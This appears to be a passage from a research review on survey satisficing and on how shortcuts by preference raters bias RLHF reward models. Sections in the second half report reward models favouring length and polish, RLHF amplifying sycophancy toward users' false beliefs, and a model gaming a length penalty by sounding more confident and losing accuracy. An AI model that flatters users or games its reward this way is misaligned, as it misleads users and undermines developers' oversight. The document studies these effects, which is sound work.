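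Their data gave less support to an interaction between ability and motivation. The advantage of the last option grew by about 0.03 percentage points with each earlier question in the interview, as expected if people were losing motivation. This growth did not differ significantly between education groups, although the ratio implies it should be steepest among the least able. The number of earlier questions also made no significant difference in the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer.

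Evidence on the role of motivation depends partly on how researchers measure it. Results for fatigue are fairly consistent, since non-differentiation and "don't know" answers both become more common toward the end of a questionnaire. Results are less consistent for the importance of the topic. Besides the null result for parents, Krosnick reports that neither acquiescence nor order effects were stronger among people who considered the topic less important, but *Personality and Survey Satisficing* cites a later study that found less acquiescence on political questions among people more interested in politics.

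### The evidence from 141 articles

Roberts and colleagues reviewed journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that used the idea of satisficing to study the quality of survey answers. They found 141 that compared groups or conditions in which satisficing should be more or less common. Significant main effects were reported in 58 of the 78 articles that examined task difficulty, 39 of the 57 that examined motivation, and 39 of the 64 that examined ability. Thirty-two of the 141 articles reported no main effects. Sixty-four articles examined more than one of the three factors and so could have tested for an interaction, and 32 of them reported one.

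A significant effect can also be the opposite of what the theory predicts, for example if better-educated people straightline more. Roberts and colleagues therefore counted, for each response pattern, how many articles reported effects in the predicted direction and how many in the opposite direction.

| Response pattern | Articles | Predicted direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
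| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| "Don't know" or no opinion | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Non-differentiation | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Skipped questions | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Middle option on a rating scale | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Speed of answering | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Extreme answers | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Reliability or consistency | 11 | 5 | 2 |

The first four patterns come from Krosnick's list. The table leaves out the other two because only one article had examined endorsing the status quo and only two had examined random answering. The literature therefore contains very little evidence for strong satisficing in its purest form, when people do not think about the question at all.

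If difficulty, ability and motivation made no difference, the significant results should split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as favorable to the theory as the 22 to 6 for response order would then occur only about once in 500 times, so chance is a poor explanation for it. A split at least as favorable as the 15 to 12 for non-differentiation would occur about 35% of the time, and the figure for acquiescence is roughly the same. These comparisons are biased toward the theory, because journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, and researchers may be more willing to report effects they predicted.

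The weak result for non-differentiation matters because this pattern is among those researchers most often use to detect satisficing. Roberts and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed findings. People may agree with statements or repeat a rating because of their personality or culture, however much effort they make. Researchers have also measured the same pattern with different topics, numbers of questions and answer scales.

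Counting articles ignores how large each study was and how large an effect it found. Many of the articles also referred to satisficing without setting out to test the theory. The reviewers struggled to decide what counted as a measure of motivation. When two of them independently coded the same article, they agreed on whether it included one only 67% of the time (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The first author settled the disagreements, so the figure of 39 out of 57 depends on those decisions.

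### Other reasons for the same answers

Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged in 1987 that they had no clear way to tell whether a respondent was satisficing. They assumed that people who made less effort would give less varied ratings, but people who sincerely thought all 13 qualities were extremely important would also give uniform ratings. Most later researchers have relied on similar indirect signs. A few have added trap questions, which catch people who are not reading, but a person can pass one and still think very little about their opinions.

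Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, criticize the common practice of treating straightliners as careless and deleting their answers. Identical answers can be accurate, especially when several questions measure the same thing. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* (2025) makes the same point about questions on a single trait. For example, someone who strongly supports lower taxes may well choose "strongly agree" for five statements in favor of them. If some of the statements opposed lower taxes, five identical answers would be much stronger evidence of carelessness, because no consistent view would produce them.

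Order effects are harder to explain as sincere opinion, since researchers assign the order at random. But many people could be satisficing even when no order effect appears. Holbrook and colleagues found smaller order effects for questions that began with a complete sentence, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" They suggest that some people start forming an answer after the first sentence and then accept the first option that matches it, while others focus on the last option they heard. These shortcuts would favor opposite ends of the list, so their effects could cancel out.

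Different signs of satisficing can also point in opposite directions. *The benefits of in situ reporting* (2026) describes an experiment in which public transit riders answered short surveys either during their trips or soon afterward. Participants rushed through 40% of the surveys during trips and 47% of those afterward, which suggests that they took more care during the trip. But they straightlined in 39% of the surveys during trips and only 28% of those afterward. People who had completed more surveys also tended to go faster. When the analysis accounted for this experience, the difference in straightlining disappeared and the difference in speed was only marginally significant. Rush hour, which might have made it harder to concentrate, did not significantly change the effect of timing on either measure.

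The causes of satisficing can be as hard to measure as satisficing itself. According to *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, most studies of motivation have measured it by asking people how interested they are in the topic. People who say they are uninterested give more "don't know" answers, which fits the theory. However, they probably also know less about the topic, so many of those answers may be honest. Interest would then measure ability as much as motivation, and the two are difficult to separate without an experiment that changes one of them.

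In January 2026, *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* argued that researchers too often blame poor survey data on low motivation and neglect cognitive ability and mental load. This criticism seems to fit research on "careless responding" better than the satisficing literature, where Roberts and colleagues found more articles on difficulty and ability than on motivation. Mental load may become more important as surveys move from interviewers to the web. The organizers of *Satisficing in Self-Completion Modes*, a 2025 European Survey Research Association conference session, warn that people face a higher mental load without an interviewer to help them.

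These problems make the theory hard to refute. Roberts and colleagues observe that when researchers find no sign of satisficing where the theory predicts it, they usually conclude that respondents were not satisficing in that setting, and rarely that the theory is wrong or incomplete. Few researchers have compared its predictions with those of a rival theory. The main effects for order and "don't know" answers are good evidence that difficulty, ability and motivation affect how people respond, but weaker evidence that a single process, cutting effort, causes all the patterns on Krosnick's list.

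Satisficing can also be common without doing much damage to the results. Vriesema and Gehlbach's *Assessing Survey Satisficing* examined a survey of 409,721 school students about their social and emotional skills. Many of the students satisficed, but the effect on data quality was more modest than the researchers had expected. YouGov's *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?* reports a 2024 experiment with 3,600 people in which political questions raised the rate of satisficing by only about one percentage point.

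Satisficing may do more damage when researchers study how answers relate to one another. In Krosnick and Alwin's data, the correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity in children was −.12 in the full sample and −.47 after they removed respondents who gave the same rating to eight or more of the 13 qualities. They took this as a sign that satisficing had hidden a real trade-off, partly because earlier studies that asked people to rank the qualities had also found a strong negative relationship.

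Some of that change may come from the method. Keeping only people whose ratings vary a lot favors those who rate some qualities high and others low, which tends to make correlations more negative even if nobody is satisficing. Rankings have a similar bias because moving one quality up the list pushes another down. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the change came from removing careless answers. Huang, Bilgen and Srivastava (2025) report in *Targeting Panelists Who Are Chronically Providing Suboptimal Responses* that the survey industry has no widely accepted standard for deciding whose answers to remove.

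## How do the two kinds of shortcut differ, and what does a reward model learn from each?

Raters may take shortcuts to save effort, or they may answer an easier question without noticing. A developer who suspects shortcuts needs to know which is happening, because paying more, collecting more labels and rewriting the question solve different problems.

### Predictions for preference raters

Neither theory was developed for AI training, but both have implications for situations a developer can observe or arrange. In the table, a cue is any feature of a response that raters can judge easily, such as length or formatting.

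| Situation | Attribute substitution | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| More pay or time | Little improvement, because raters believe they have already answered the question | Fewer shortcuts, if raters are able to do better |
| Late in a session | Similar reliance on the cue, perhaps rising as tired raters check their intuitions less | More shortcuts as motivation falls |
| Harder items | More errors, in the direction of the cue | More errors, toward a cue, toward one side of the screen or in no particular direction |
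| Rater alerted | A warning about the specific cue helps some raters, but a general request for care helps little | A general request for care helps if it raises motivation |
| Same rater labels the pair again | Usually the same label, even if the responses switch sides | Random choosers often change their label, and raters who favor one side tend to reverse it if the responses switch sides |
| Agreement between raters | High if they use the same cue | Low among random choosers, high among those who favor the same side or cue |

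The first row gives the clearest contrast. Since satisficing depends partly on motivation, pay that makes raters care about accuracy should reduce it, though pay per task could increase it by rewarding speed. A rater who has substituted an easier question already feels confident and has little reason to spend longer on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether higher stakes reduce reasoning errors such as base-rate neglect. When they raised the stakes 100-fold, to more than a month's income, participants took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved very little or not at all. Extra effort alone therefore did not correct these errors, though preference rating is a different task and may respond better to pay.

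Changes over a session are harder to interpret. A rise in shortcuts would fit satisficing, but it could also come from weaker monitoring of intuitions, and practice could hide the effect of fatigue. Earlier items can also change how later ones look. Eckman and colleagues point out that a social media post may seem milder when it follows a hateful one. This contrast probably matters less when raters compare two responses than when they score one, since a terrible earlier response should make both new ones look better.

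Harder items are the least useful for telling the two theories apart. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes more disagreement in preference data on complex or ambiguous prompts. Both theories predict this, but so does the Bradley-Terry model without any shortcuts, under which raters split more when two responses are close in quality. The direction of the errors is more informative. If nearly all the mistakes on hard items favor the longer response, raters are not choosing at random.

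A warning about one cue can also mislead a developer who checks only that cue. A satisficer who learns that length is a poor guide can switch to formatting, which takes just as little effort. The warning would then seem to work, although the labels might be no better.

### Why one label cannot tell them apart

Suppose two raters wrongly choose response A in the bread example. One sees A's tidy layout, feels that A is more helpful, and never doubts that judgment. The other has 50 pairs left to label, skims both responses, and settles for A because it looks thorough. The first has substituted layout for helpfulness and the second is a weak satisficer, but both record "A preferred to B".

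Satisficing can also make substitution more likely, because a rater who is saving effort is less likely to question a first impression. Eckman and colleagues relate satisficing to the psychological theory that people are "cognitive misers" who try to minimize mental effort. But substitution doesn't depend on a wish to save effort. A rater can read every word of both responses and still mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

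To separate the theories, a researcher has to change either how hard raters work or how easily the cue comes to mind. Suppose raters choose the formatted response in 70% of pairs where the plain one is better. The researcher then offers a bonus for accuracy, and raters spend 50% longer on each pair. If the 70% falls to 40%, satisficing explains much of the original result. If it stays at 70%, substitution is the better explanation. The researcher needs the timing records because an unchanged figure would mean little if the bonus had not made raters work harder.

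Alternatively, the researcher could keep the pay the same and strip the formatting from both responses. Raters who had substituted formatting for helpfulness should choose the better response more often, unless another cue takes its place. Satisficers would still want to save effort, so they should turn to another shortcut, such as length or whichever response they read first.

Neither experiment fully separates the two kinds of shortcut. Extra effort can lead people to check an intuition as well as to read more, and Enke and colleagues found the largest improvements when people relied less on intuition. Removing headings also makes a long response harder to read, which could itself encourage satisficing. A researcher who varied both the bonus and the formatting in one experiment could at least test whether the bonus reduced reliance on formatting.

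### Random, positional and substituted labels

The type of shortcut also determines how much damage it does. Suppose one response scores 1 point higher than another on helpfulness, the target attribute, but 2 points lower on a heuristic attribute such as polish. A careful rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference in helpfulness, and picks the more helpful response with probability sigmoid(1), or about 0.73.

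Suppose only 60% of raters are careful. They contribute 0.6 × 0.73 = 0.44 to the better response's share of the labels, and the rest of its share depends on what the other 40% do.

If the other 40% choose at random, they pick the better response half the time:

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.64

The better response still wins clearly, with 64%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model of carelessness, in which an annotator either judges a pair properly or flips a coin.

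If the 40% substitute, they follow the same formula as careful raters but apply it to the heuristic attribute. Their chance of picking the better response is sigmoid(−2), or about 0.12:

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.44 + 0.05 = 0.49

The better response now narrowly loses, even though most raters judged it carefully. With these gaps, the majority flips once about 38% of raters substitute. No number of random choosers could flip it, because they favor neither response.

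Finally, suppose the 40% pick the response on the left nine times in ten, and the better response is always on the right:

0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.44 + 0.04 = 0.48

This is slightly worse than substitution, but much easier to fix. If the developer randomizes the sides, the better response is on the left half the time, where it wins 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.80 of the labels. The average of 0.48 and 0.80 is 0.64, the same as with random choosers. The raters are as careless as before, but their preference for the left no longer helps one response more than the other. Randomizing the sides doesn't fix substitution, because a response looks equally polished on either side.

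### When more labels help

When the shortcut is random choice, collecting more labels for the same pair makes the majority more reliable. A single label favors the better response 64% of the time, and a majority of 101 independent labels does so more than 99% of the time. When the shortcut is substitution, the better response's chance of winning the majority falls from 49% with one label to about 39% with 101, 19% with 1,001, and less than 1% with 10,001. Extra labels bring the result closer to what most of the rater population would choose, so they help only if most of that population would choose the better response.

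Even when some raters choose at random, more labels recover the order of the two responses but not the size of the gap. A 64% share implies a reward difference of 0.57 instead of the true 1, however many labels are collected. A developer who knew that 40% of the labels were coin flips could correct for them, since (0.64 − 0.20) / 0.60 gives the original share of 0.73. To correct for substitution, the developer would need much more information, including which cue raters used and how far apart the responses were on it.

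*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to a different problem, the possibility that stressful work changes what raters prefer. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing a response has shifted by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall probability shifts by 3 points, regardless of how many raters there are.

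They also calculate what happens when raters who work under the same conditions make similar errors. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are only as precise as labels from about 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the 3-point shift but makes it harder to measure. These values are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

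A developer who dropped raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would catch those who choose at random, but on some pairs might also drop careful raters and keep those who substitute. In the example with gaps of 1 and −2, two careful raters would choose the same response 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 79% for two who substitute (0.12² + 0.88²) and 50% for two who choose at random. The substituters agree more because the responses differ more in polish than in helpfulness. The same percentages apply to one rater who labels the pair twice, if the second judgment is independent of the first, so a rater's consistency isn't a sign of care either.

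### What the reward model learns

A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so substitution can affect it even when no majority flips. When two responses are equally helpful but differ by 2 in polish, careful raters and random choosers both split evenly, which gives the model no reason to reward polish. Substituters pick the more polished response 88% of the time. If they are 40% of the raters, the more polished response gets 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.65 of the labels, and a model that fits this share exactly gives it a reward 0.63 higher. From many such pairs, the model can learn to add reward for polish in responses that no human has rated.

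The reward model cannot learn a preference for the left side this way, because it scores each response separately, without information about its position on the screen. Annotators' preference for the left could still do harm if position correlated with something visible in the text. For example, if a developer always put a newer model's responses on the left, the reward model could learn to favor that model's style.

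Substituted labels can also score higher than random ones on accuracy, the usual measure. Suppose the more polished response is also the more helpful one in 70 of 100 pairs, with gaps of the same size as before. The more helpful response gets 79% of the labels when it is also the more polished one, and 49% when it isn't. Overall, 70% of the labels are correct, compared with 64% if the same 40% of raters had chosen at random. A developer who compared the two datasets by accuracy would therefore prefer the one that trains the reward model to reward polish for its own sake.

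The next stage of training can magnify a small bias. In the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyze, an extra reward of Δr for one response multiplies the odds of the language model producing it over another by exp(Δr / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a shared bias moves a pair's win rate from 50% to 53%, Δr is about 0.12. If λ is 0.1, this more than triples the odds.

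Agreement with the user is one cue that raters might reward in place of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) worked out when this bias would reach the trained model. They consider pairs in which one response endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they compute the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer the endorsing response, and then average over the pairs. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the reward model will on average favor endorsement, and a small amount of optimization will make the language model endorse false beliefs more often.

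Because log-odds change steeply near 0% and 100%, the average can differ from a count of wins. If the endorsing response gets 60% of the labels in nine pairs and 2% in a tenth, the average is slightly negative. A few errors that nearly every rater rejects can therefore offset many that a narrow majority accepts.

Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they compared 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake with 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several responses to these prompts, that response endorsed the mistake more often as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made endorsement less common.

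This is good evidence that optimization strengthens a bias already in the reward, but it does not show that raters took a shortcut. As Shapira and colleagues note, a rater who shares the user's misconception may prefer the response that endorses it because that response matches the rater's own belief. That rater could have judged accuracy carefully and still been wrong.

### Swapping labels on purpose

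Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much random error a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons that Anthropic had released, then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on each version of the data. Both models were small by current standards, and larger ones might tolerate more error.

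The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one in 8,552 test comparisons. According to curves fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong before the swaps.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It didn't drop to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, until 50% were swapped and the training labels contained no information. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why accuracy held up better than the margin. Random swaps pull every pair's win rate toward 50%, which shrinks the margin, but they don't reverse the order of the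 responses until more than half the labels are wrong. For a pair with a true reward difference of 1, the formula implies that the difference halves when about 24% of labels are swapped, which is between Wu's two figures.

Wu's percentages are not shares of careless raters. Someone who chooses at random will pick the response that a careful rater would have chosen about half the time, so 40% random choosers do the same damage as swapping 20% of careful labels:

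0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.58 + 0.05 = 0.64

By this conversion, the margin would halve when coin flips made up about a third of the labels for DeBERTa and two-thirds for Gemma.

Random swaps imitate mental coin-flipping well, and also a preference for one side when the developer has randomized the sides. They do not imitate substitution, because Wu chose which labels to swap without regard to how the responses looked, while a rater who goes by polish makes the same kind of error whenever the more polished response is worse. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and favored particular directions, which suggests that uniform random swaps are too simple a model of real errors. The 16.3% and 32.6% figures therefore do not measure how much substitution a reward model can tolerate.

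Wu's second experiment came somewhat closer to realistic errors. Wu swapped the labels for either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins, where one response was clearly better, or the 30% with the smallest, rather than for a random 30%. For DeBERTa, errors on the close pairs reversed the model's preference in 40% of test comparisons, relative to a model trained on the original labels, while errors on the clear pairs reversed it in 23%. Swapping half of all labels at random reversed it in 44%, only slightly more than the errors on close pairs.

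This matters because raters are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, whether through satisficing, substitution or honest uncertainty. But Wu's test is harsher than guessing, because it reversed the label on every close pair it targeted, whereas raters who guessed would get about half right. Raters who followed a misleading cue would be more likely to reverse labels consistently, but only where the cue favored the worse response.

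Randomly swapping labels also strengthened the link between reward and length. The correlation was .16 in the model trained on the original labels, .22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and .29 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information about quality, the correlation fell to .15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the responses, reached .39. The model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

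Swapping half the labels at random removed any preference raters had for length from the data, so that last result must have come from the model or the training process. A correlation between reward and length is therefore weak evidence that raters substituted length for helpfulness, since random carelessness can produce the same correlation. To find out what raters did, a researcher has to examine the labels.

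Wu also tested whether the damage affected which responses a reward model selects. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses, had the reward models select the ones they scored highest, and scored those picks with a model trained on the original labels. With 50% of labels swapped, the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the faulty models' own scores for their picks rose steadily as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

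### Correcting for one cue

If a reward model has learned to favor a cue, a developer can try to remove the bias afterward, for example by subtracting reward for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with an existing reward model and added a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

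Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", a term that concerns the trained model rather than the rater. When length earned less reward, the language model earned reward by expressing confidence, which reward models also tend to favor. This could happen without the correction increasing the reward model's reliance on confidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the standard method of subtracting one cue leaves measured reliance on the others unchanged on the data used to estimate the correction. The shift appears only when a language model trains against the corrected reward and starts producing different responses.

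Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because a model pushed to be brief has less room to work through a question. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly. Still, a developer who had tested only for length would have counted the correction as a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another cue.

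## Do preference raters answer an easier question than the one asked?

A reward model's biases are weak evidence of what its raters did, so a test of substitution has to use the raters' own judgments. If raters substitute an easier attribute, such as confidence of tone, for the target attribute, their overall preferences should match other people's judgments of the easier attribute more closely than careful judgments of the target. The test only works if the two attributes favor different answers, as they do in the Tom W. problem.

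### Quality, errors and assertiveness

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the early study closest to this design. One group of online workers scored responses from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, or refusing a reasonable request. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets.

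The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the errors, using a regression method that drops predictors that add little. Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency with the request, such as a summary misreporting a figure from the article. The other four types were too rare for the researchers to learn much about their effects.

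The low weight on factual errors has at least two explanations. Raters may have cared little about accuracy, or the error marks may have been unreliable, which would also shrink the weight. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

A second experiment was more informative because it varied the suspected cue. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and generated some responses without such instructions. Separate groups scored the quality of the 1,500 new responses, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also labeled about 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

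| Style requested | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported too few factual errors in every style, but the shortfall depended on tone. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but only about a tenth of it for assertive ones (2.2% versus 24.6%). From cautious to assertive responses, the raters' rate fell by two-thirds while the researchers' rate doubled. The researchers labeled only about 60 responses per style, so the doubling could be chance, but the gap between raters and researchers on assertive responses is much too large for that. Inconsistency errors followed the same pattern. The complexity of the language made little difference to how many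 factual errors raters reported.

This is good evidence that tone influenced a judgment about facts, but it is less clear that raters thought they had judged the facts. The instructions told them to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of responses. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, that allowed less than three minutes to read both responses and look for seven types of error. A rater who decided to skip the checking would also have had to rely on tone, which would be satisficing.

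Overall quality correlated at .68 with assertiveness and .53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues did not report the correlation between quality and their own error labels, which is needed to test for substitution. The .68 may also be too high. The workers who rated assertiveness answered an item labeled "persuasiveness", which asked how assertive and persuasive the response was, and a correct, well-argued response is often more persuasive. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Refusals are both unassertive and unhelpful, so including them could raise the correlation, and Hosking and colleagues do not say whether they left them out.

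As an attention check, the study also included some responses that answered a different request from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their specific judgments. If so, substitution can run in the other direction, with raters answering "is this response any good?" instead of "is it accurate?"

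### Judging summaries without the article

Another way to find out what raters rely on is to withhold the information they need to judge the target attribute. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, did this with summaries that 12 systems produced for 100 news articles. In one task, workers saw only the summaries and rated how good each one seemed. In another, workers from the same pool also saw the article and rated how well each summary captured its key points. For a more objective measure of coverage, the researchers split a reference summary of each article into single facts, and workers checked which of those facts each summary contained. The resulting score penalized summaries longer than the reference.

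Averaged by system, the scores given with the article correlated at .926 with those given without it, but at −.093 with the fact-based measure. For individual summaries, the correlations were .526 and .075. People who had the article therefore rated much like people who had never seen it, as one would expect if they were judging how good a summary looks.

Length explains only part of this. In a smaller comparison, summaries by GPT-3 (an OpenAI model) and BART (an older summarization model) averaged the same number of words. Workers preferred GPT-3's summaries whether or not they had the article, even though those summaries contained 27% of the reference facts, compared with 37% for BART's.

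The measure of the target is weak because a good summary can choose different facts from the reference, and workers scored the reference summaries themselves below every system in that comparison. The length penalty also matters a great deal. Scores given with the article correlated at .875 with length, but the published averages for the 12 systems imply that length also correlated at about .76 with the share of reference facts covered, before the penalty. Longer summaries did contain more of the important information. Workers who favored them may have judged coverage reasonably well, rather than using length as a crude shortcut, and paid too little attention to conciseness, although the instructions asked for all *and only* the important points.

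The correlation of −.093 is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 systems. If those systems were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.6 to .5. The correlation of .926 is much more precise, with a range of about .75 to .98. The study therefore shows that reading the article changed the scores surprisingly little, but it does not show that the scores were unrelated to coverage.

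### When people reject the cue

Because real responses differ in many ways at once, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, or vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to reduce it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would apply to both. For each feature, three people and four reward models judged each of 100 pairs.

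A majority of people preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models preferred it in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People could declare a tie, so they did not necessarily prefer the shorter or plainer version in the remaining pairs. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −.12 for people and +.36 for the reward models. For length alone, the correlations were −.09 and +.67.

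The people in this study did not mistake length for quality, although a developer might have inferred from these reward models that people do. The training data may partly explain the mismatch. In a sample of the pairs that the reward models had learned from, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one. Wu's label-swapping experiment is consistent with this, since random errors alone strengthened the link between reward and length.

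Inferring a human bias from a reward model's bias sometimes works. The reward models preferred the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People also chose the more flattering version in roughly half the pairs, slightly more often than the models did. A model's bias can resemble a human one, exaggerate it, or have no human counterpart, and distinguishing these cases requires data from people.

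The two tasks differed, so these results need not conflict with those of Hosking and colleagues. Readers can see when a response has been padded without adding information, but they can't see a factual error unless they know the fact. Raters are most likely to judge an easier attribute in place of accuracy when they can't see the errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues altered style without intending to change accuracy, so their pairs show whether people like a cue but provide little evidence about whether people use it to judge something they can't see.

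Their participants also worked under conditions that encouraged careful judgment. They had passed a screening test for AI tasks and had to write a detailed justification for each choice. Their pay rates suggest they had about four minutes per pair, compared with less than a minute and a half for the workers who scored quality in the earlier study. Changing only one feature probably also made it easier to notice. People who rejected padding under these conditions might still reward length on an ordinary labeling job. For vagueness, the questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers themselves served as the three judges. That result is therefore only weak evidence about ordinary raters.

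### Expertise, time and question order

People who know a subject can judge the target more directly, so they should substitute less, like the painters in Kahneman's example. Some evidence on AI responses fits this prediction. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzes votes by general users who compared AI answers that included web citations. Citations that supported the text made an answer more likely to win, with a coefficient of 0.29 in a Bradley-Terry model, but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27. Users seem to have rewarded the presence of citations without checking whether they supported the text.

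*SciArena* (2025) reports a similar comparison, in which researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. They favored answers whose citations supported the text. Length affected their votes less than it affected those of general users comparing web-search answers (coefficients of 0.141 and 0.33). If both projects scaled length the same way, a one-unit advantage in length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54% among the researchers and about 58% among the general users.

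Even the smaller figure may overstate how much the researchers favored longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the researchers' votes, controlling for which models wrote the two answers and how much unique content each contained. An answer one standard deviation longer was then 1.2 percentage points *less* likely to win, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the original link probably arose because better models tended to write longer answers. The researchers also slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources. Two of the four language models that judged the same pairs, Gemma and Qwen, still strongly favored longer answers after these adjustments. The researchers therefore had plenty of opportunity to choose by length but mostly did not.

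Besides differing in expertise, the general users and the researchers asked different questions and compared different models. A better test would have both kinds of rater judge the same responses. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) did this with replies to people who had posted about their distress on Reddit. A language model wrote some replies as a friend and others as a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the poster's view of who was to blame, while the therapist replies more often suggested another way of seeing things. Lay raters found the two kinds about equally helpful. When lay raters were asked directly whether a reply endorsed the poster's view, a majority recognized the endorsement in 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified.

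Lay raters may therefore have left endorsement out of their views on helpfulness partly because they didn't notice it. They may also have noticed it and seen no harm in it. Chi and colleagues consider endorsement potentially harmful because it can reinforce a distressing interpretation, but someone who wants a friend to take their side might disagree.

There is less evidence on time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether factual claims were true, some with the help of search results or a model's explanation. The correlation between time spent and accuracy was only .099. If people are answering an easier question, extra time should help little, but this correlation is weak support because people chose how long to spend. They may have spent longer on the claims they found hardest, which would hide any benefit. Published studies of people judging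 AI responses seem to have measured time without varying it, so the best experimental evidence is still the finding by Enke and colleagues that people who worked longer when the stakes were high barely improved on reasoning problems.

Hosking and colleagues varied the order of questions. Some workers checked for errors and then gave an overall score, while others rated only quality. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors that group had marked. This resembles the dating study, in which an earlier question seemed to bring an attribute to mind. But the stronger correlations are between each worker's score and their own error marks, while the weaker ones are between a worker's score and someone else's error marks. A worker who notices a mistake will tend to mark it and lower the score, whereas another worker may never have noticed it, so the first group's correlations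 would be higher even if order had no effect. Comparing both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group would remove this problem.

### Taste, evidence and ignorance

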